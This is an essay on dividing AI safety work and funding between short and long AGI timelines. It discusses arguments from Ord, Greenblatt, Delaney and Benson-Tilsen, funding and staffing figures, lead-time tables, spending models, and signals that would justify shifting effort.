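In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) thinks people who work on AI safety may be doing too little for the case in which AGI comes late. In the leading comment on the essay, Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, accepts that timelines should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short ones.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. His probability for the short scenario is therefore close to the one in the worked example, so his different answer has to come from leverage. Besides neglect, he mentions that plans are easier to design for a world that has changed little. He also thinks that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier situations, and that people think more clearly about dangers that are close and concrete.

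His other argument is that most work aimed at short timelines should remain useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines would help less if AGI comes early. A method for monitoring today's AI agents may still help in 2035, and the people who developed it will be more experienced.

Work aimed at one scenario can also help in another, which can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose work aimed at the short scenario has 60% of the effect in the medium scenario that work designed for the medium scenario would have, while work aimed at the medium scenario is only 20% as effective in the short scenario as work designed for it. Leaving out the long scenario, work aimed at the short scenario is worth 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.78, and work aimed at the medium scenario is worth 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.71. If the 20% figure stays fixed, aiming at the short scenario is worth more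 whenever the 60% figure is above about 50%.

That figure is believable for some technical research, but too high for work closely tied to one company, one government or today's models. One reader also doubted that a focus on short timelines does little harm if AGI comes late. AI companies have argued that AGI is coming soon, so they should lead the field to make it safe, and the reader thinks they then sped up its development. The objection Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that much of the work should aim to improve the future after people have avoided takeover, and that such work may have more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either part, but is very unsure.

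Delaney also argues that people who prepare for early arrival can switch to slower projects if AGI doesn't come, while those who prepare for late arrival may get no chance to switch. But some slow work can't wait, because it needs many steps in sequence or years of growth. Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. For someone who is 60% sure that current methods suffice, the mixture in the previous section puts that date around the start of 2030, roughly four years before the median.

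### Working where there is time to succeed

The argument from risk can also favor preparing for long timelines. Someone who thinks early AGI will almost certainly end in disaster may do more good by preparing for cases where AGI comes late and safety work has a real chance of succeeding. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for assuming you will draw the card you need, because you lose without it.

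Both arguments fit the same model, in which the chance of avoiding takeover, *P*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases. A small extra effort then raises *P* in proportion to *P* × (1 − *P*), which is greatest when *P* is 50% and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain.

| Chance of avoiding takeover if AGI comes early | Chance if it comes late | Where the same effort raises the chance more |
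|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | Early, by a factor of 3.4 |
| 50% | 75% | Early, by a factor of 1.3 |
| 20% | 80% | Equal |
| 5% | 40% | Late, by a factor of 5.1 |

Optimists should therefore worry most about early arrival, and extreme pessimists should put more of their effort into late arrival. Many people would expect the reverse, since pessimists often call for urgent work. Even in the last row, work on early scenarios could be worth more if neglect meant that a year of it moved an early scenario more than five times as far along the curve as a late one. Nobody has measured the shape of the curve, so the table is better for finding out why two people disagree than for calculating an answer.

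Pessimism can also lower the value of success. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under a range of assumptions, a high estimate of existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity lasts five centuries on average, so surviving the present danger saves a fairly short future. If the risk is 1% a century, the average is a hundred centuries. The argument loses its force if the danger is high now but falls soon, as it might if people get through the arrival of AGI safely. In Forethought's terms, people who expect early AGI to bring wars and coups even without an AI takeover should lower *v* as well as *p*.

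All these calculations treat the date of AGI as fixed, but some work is meant to delay it. With the relative values from the worked example, moving one percentage point of probability from the short scenario to the medium one is worth 0.40 × 1.4 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.51 to the pessimist in the last row of the table. That is more than the 0.40 the programme could achieve by preparing for the short scenario. For the optimist in the first row, the same shift is worth 0.95 × 1.4 − 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.53, but more than half of that comes from Forethought's uncertain estimate that a later future is better. Without that estimate, the shift is worth 0.35 to the pessimist and 0.15 to the optimist.

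## Divide safety work among projects, funders and careers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the field puts too much of its money and talent into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that this would be a mistake even if AGI were probably that close. Each funder supports the few projects at the top of its list. If all funders agree that fast projects matter most, they all fund those, and a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to find a funder, so funders rarely see a good one.

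Suppose everyone agrees that doubling the spending on fast projects would always do 7 units of good and doubling it on slow ones would always do 3. The best division is 70% to 30%, because an extra dollar then does the same good in either. If funders put 95% into fast projects, an extra dollar does about eight times as much good in slow ones. Funders can be right about timelines and still overfund fast projects this way if none of them checks what the others are funding.

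Benson-Tilsen would fund more work on making people more intelligent. He thinks that if alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is too hard for today's researchers but not for more intelligent ones, producing such researchers a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. He would also fund what he calls "confrontation-worthy empathy". He imagines someone who understands an AI researcher so deeply that they can say "if you succeed, everyone will die" and the researcher can take it in. He admits that this is an extremely high bar, and a funder would struggle to tell whether a project was getting closer to it.

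One of Ord's critics makes the opposite complaint, that people who study problems other than alignment tend to assume they have decades and almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon. The critic's best answer is to pause AI. Both complaints could be right, since a field can neglect slow projects and also do a lot of research that would arrive too late.

### Where the money and people go

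Settling the matter would require sorting current safety work by when it is expected to produce results. Delaney suggests this, but the available figures break the work down only by funder, organisation or topic.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, lists 13 funders. Their expected donations for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million listed for 2025, although the list counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The closest match to Benson-Tilsen's first proposal is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", worth $2–4 million, or 0.1–0.2% of the total. He now has some influence over funding as one of 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which expects to give about $45 million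 in its first round.

Funding is available for some slow safety work. In September, Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. New organisations usually take years to become effective, so Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is evidently also preparing for AGI to arrive later than next year.

In older figures, safety funding leans towards work that pays off quickly. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes an analysis in which 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which mostly test existing models. The figure is second-hand, and the sum is small by today's standards.

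The gap is clearer in staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. About 100 of the technical staff work at organisations that specialise in evaluating models. Only 12, or 2%, work at active organisations that specialise in theory, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. The counts are estimates from team pages and publications, and theorists who work alone are especially easy to miss. One commenter suspected the true total was 1.5 to 2 times as high.

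These figures support Benson-Tilsen's complaint about basic theory and human enhancement, but not about training and new organisations, which attract large funders even though they also take years.

### How long the work takes

The table compares two timelines. In the first, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or 4.4% a year. In the second, the chance is 15% a year, or 80% within ten years. The lead times are rough estimates.

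| Kind of work | Time to pay off | Chance of being in time at 4.4% a year | Chance at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work on present models, policies inside AI companies, emergency plans for governments | 1 year | 96% | 85% |
| Training researchers, founding organisations, writing books | 5 years | 80% | 44% |
| Basic theory, new research fields, long-term institutions | 15 years | 51% | 9% |

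On the first timeline, a 15-year project is a better choice than a one-year project if its success would do about twice as much good. On the second, its success would have to do about ten times as much good. Someone confident in a short timeline can therefore still support a few slow projects, but only exceptional ones.

Ord gives the example of writing a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, win a contract, write it, and wait for it to be published and for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he has since met many people who say it led them to work on such risks. This is one success, and he can report it only because AGI did not come first, but the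 80% estimate doesn't depend on it.

If AGI arrives early, a five-year training programme loses more value than a book does, because most of the programme's value comes from the years people work afterwards. For example, a researcher might choose between training for five years and then working for ten, or starting now and working for 15. Either way, their work stops being useful when AGI arrives.

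| | AGI at 4.4% a year | AGI at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing the training in time | 80% | 44% |
| Expected years of work after training | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Expected years of work without training | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Gain in productivity needed to justify training | 1.7x | 2.6x |

If training doubles what the researcher achieves in a year, it is worth doing on the first timeline but not on the second. Students who do useful research while they train need a smaller gain for training to be worthwhile. Work done now may be more valuable than later work because fewer people are doing it, and training would then need to produce a larger gain.

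Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, while the chance of being too late removes only part of its value. On the 15% timeline, that chance removes more than half of a five-year project's value, so fewer slow options would remain the best.

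### A spread for the field, a speciality for each person

A field should spread its effort because each kind of work has diminishing returns, but a person who divides a week between monitoring AI agents, training students and pure mathematics will probably do all three badly.

People also differ in what they can do. Suppose that in a year, an engineer at an AI company can do 10 units of work that helps if AGI arrives early or 4 units that helps if it arrives late, while a student can do 2 or 8. If both divide their time evenly, together they produce 6 units for early arrival and 6 for late arrival. If the engineer prepares only for early arrival and the student only for late arrival, they produce 10 and 8. So they should make different choices even if they agree about the probabilities.

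Delaney applies this to careers. He thinks people at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence later, which is a reason for them to focus on longer timelines. Politics can also matter, since someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI regulation might prepare proposals for a later government.

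The right speciality also depends on who is likely to build AGI. Simeon Campos compared governance strategies for AGI arriving before and after 2030. He expected an early AGI to come from one of the fewer than 15 organisations already trying to build it. If AGI came later, he expected more companies and some governments to be competing, with China more likely to lead. His percentages are his confidence that a strategy is more promising in one period than in the other.

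| Strategy | When it is more promising | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Get AI companies to think harder about what could go wrong | Before 2030 | 85% |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Improve how AI companies govern themselves | Before 2030 | 75% |
| Build the AI safety community in general | After 2030 | 90% |
| Build an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% |
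| Work with national governments | After 2030 | 65% |

One reader objected that being 90% confident that community building is more useful on a long timeline doesn't show how much more useful it is. The advice is also dated. Campos wrote in late 2022, when 2030 was more than seven years away, and he doubted that even seven years was enough to win strong national policies. He also leaned towards not publicising the dangers of AGI on a short timeline, because this might draw governments into the race. He held this view only for a period when governments knew little about AGI, which is no longer the case.

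Campos thought that planning for a distribution of dates was too demanding for individuals and small organisations, and that they should instead choose a year by which to have solved their part of the problem. He thought large funders should plan for the whole distribution. Although he expected AGI fairly soon, he wanted them to fund work that would matter later, such as AI safety in China. A critic warned that people who plan for one year may take risks that look good only if that year is right. The danger is greatest when others bear the risk, as when a group uses up the field's goodwill on a desperate campaign.

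### Work now or prepare to work later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues for leaving some work until later. Distant dangers are hard to see clearly, so someone who spends ten years on one may find they chose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or that others would have solved it anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have had later.

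Other work gains from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort by changing course sooner. Skills and good management help in every later year. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a time, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to begin early because each step depends on the last, though he was least sure how many years this requires.

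Ord therefore advised the field to spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and growing, and to leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. At the time, surveyed experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most-cited experts gave 2050. That decade is over, and Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038. By his reasoning, much more of the field's effort should now go to direct work on specific risks, and someone confident in a short timeline should shift even more. But money and general skills keep their value better than specific research if the danger differs from what people expected.

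### How fast to spend

Funders face the same choice with money. The Center on Long-Term Risk model, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, searches for the spending plan that maximizes the chance that AGI goes well. For each year, it multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well given how prepared people are by then, and it adds up the results. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so rushing is wasteful. But influence over AI developers halves about every 2.8 years, so a funder can't buy it all in advance.

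The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with separate rows for how hard it is to make AGI go well.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. When time is short, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance. With more time, small early grants barely improve the odds, so it is better to let the capital grow until there is enough to make a difference. Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, below every figure in the table.

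In the model, a reserve is also valuable. If funders get a clear warning six months before AGI and can spend 10% of their money in that time, the chance of success is 36% higher, in relative terms, than with no warning. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it is 56% higher. The possibility of a warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand in the model, so it doesn't justify hoarding. The reserve is useful only if funders recognise the warning and already know what they would buy.

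Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs himself, and he thought about some for only five minutes. The model also leaves out most research by other people, and any effect that spending might have on when AGI arrives. A second version tracks the community's capacity for work instead of its money. In that version, the all-out effort begins only after the single most likely year for AGI. This can make sense if the community is growing fast enough, but a reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk paper who noticed it wondered whether it discredited the model.

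Saved money can also disappear. The paper counted about $32 billion in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

### What a wrong date costs

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a wrong timeline. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). If a funder is nearly certain of the medium timeline but learns that the short one is right, changing its spending to match raises its chance of success by about 40%. Correcting the opposite mistake raises it by about 20%.

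Those figures are for a problem of medium difficulty. If the problem is hard, the worst mistake is to be wrongly confident of a short timeline, because the funder then spends money that it could have let grow. In either case, changing the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points makes almost no difference, while being certain of the wrong date does far more harm.

Someone who compares a project's length with their median AGI forecast will reject a five-year project if that median is four years away. If the median is still four years away when they look again in 2028 and 2030, they will keep rejecting projects that they would have had time to finish. They can avoid this by asking how likely each project is to finish before AGI arrives.

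Overwork can also reduce the total work a researcher does before AGI arrives, so even a confident short timeline is a poor reason to risk one's health. Suppose a researcher does 50% more work than usual for three years, then burns out and does nothing for two. If AGI arrives at the end of the third year, they gain a year and a half of work. If it takes five years or longer, they lose half a year. On average, the sprint gains about 0.14 years of work if AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year and loses about 0.27 if the chance is 4.4%. If recovery takes three years instead of two, the sprint loses work on average in both cases.

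Ord worries that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, the public may dismiss the people who warned about it, just when governments might be readier to act. He suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That message is less memorable than a single year, but it won't look false if 2028 begins without AGI. He also advises people who take long timelines seriously to compromise less to please the current leaders of companies and governments, since others may be in charge by the time AGI arrives.

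### When to divide the work again

A funder or research group can decide in advance what would make it change its plans. It needs only a short list of large changes in probability, because small ones hardly affect the best plan. For example, it should move a lot of money and people if the chance that AI research is fully automated within three years rises from 20% to 50%, but not if it rises only to 25%.

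| Observation | Where to move effort |
|---|---|
| AI progress doubles in speed again, on measures that outsiders can check, without a matching rise in compute | Safety work on present models and emergency policy |
| An AI agent improves over six months in a real job about as much as a new employee does | The same |
| Compute growth falls to about 1.5x a year, and AI's progress slows with it | Training, basic theory and long-term institutions |
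| A different kind of AI, a new company or a government project takes the lead | Work that doesn't depend on today's models or companies |
| Governments agree on a long pause and can enforce it | Slow projects, and ways to check that everyone complies |
| Most funders move into the same kind of work | Good projects that they have left out |

The last row applies even if nobody's timeline has changed. If the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 goes mostly to fast projects, the case for funding a slow one gets stronger.

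New evidence should change people's plans for new projects more readily than their plans for projects already under way. A five-year training programme that has run for four years needs only one more. Even if its director moves from the 4.4% timeline to the 15% one, the programme still has an 85% chance of finishing in time.
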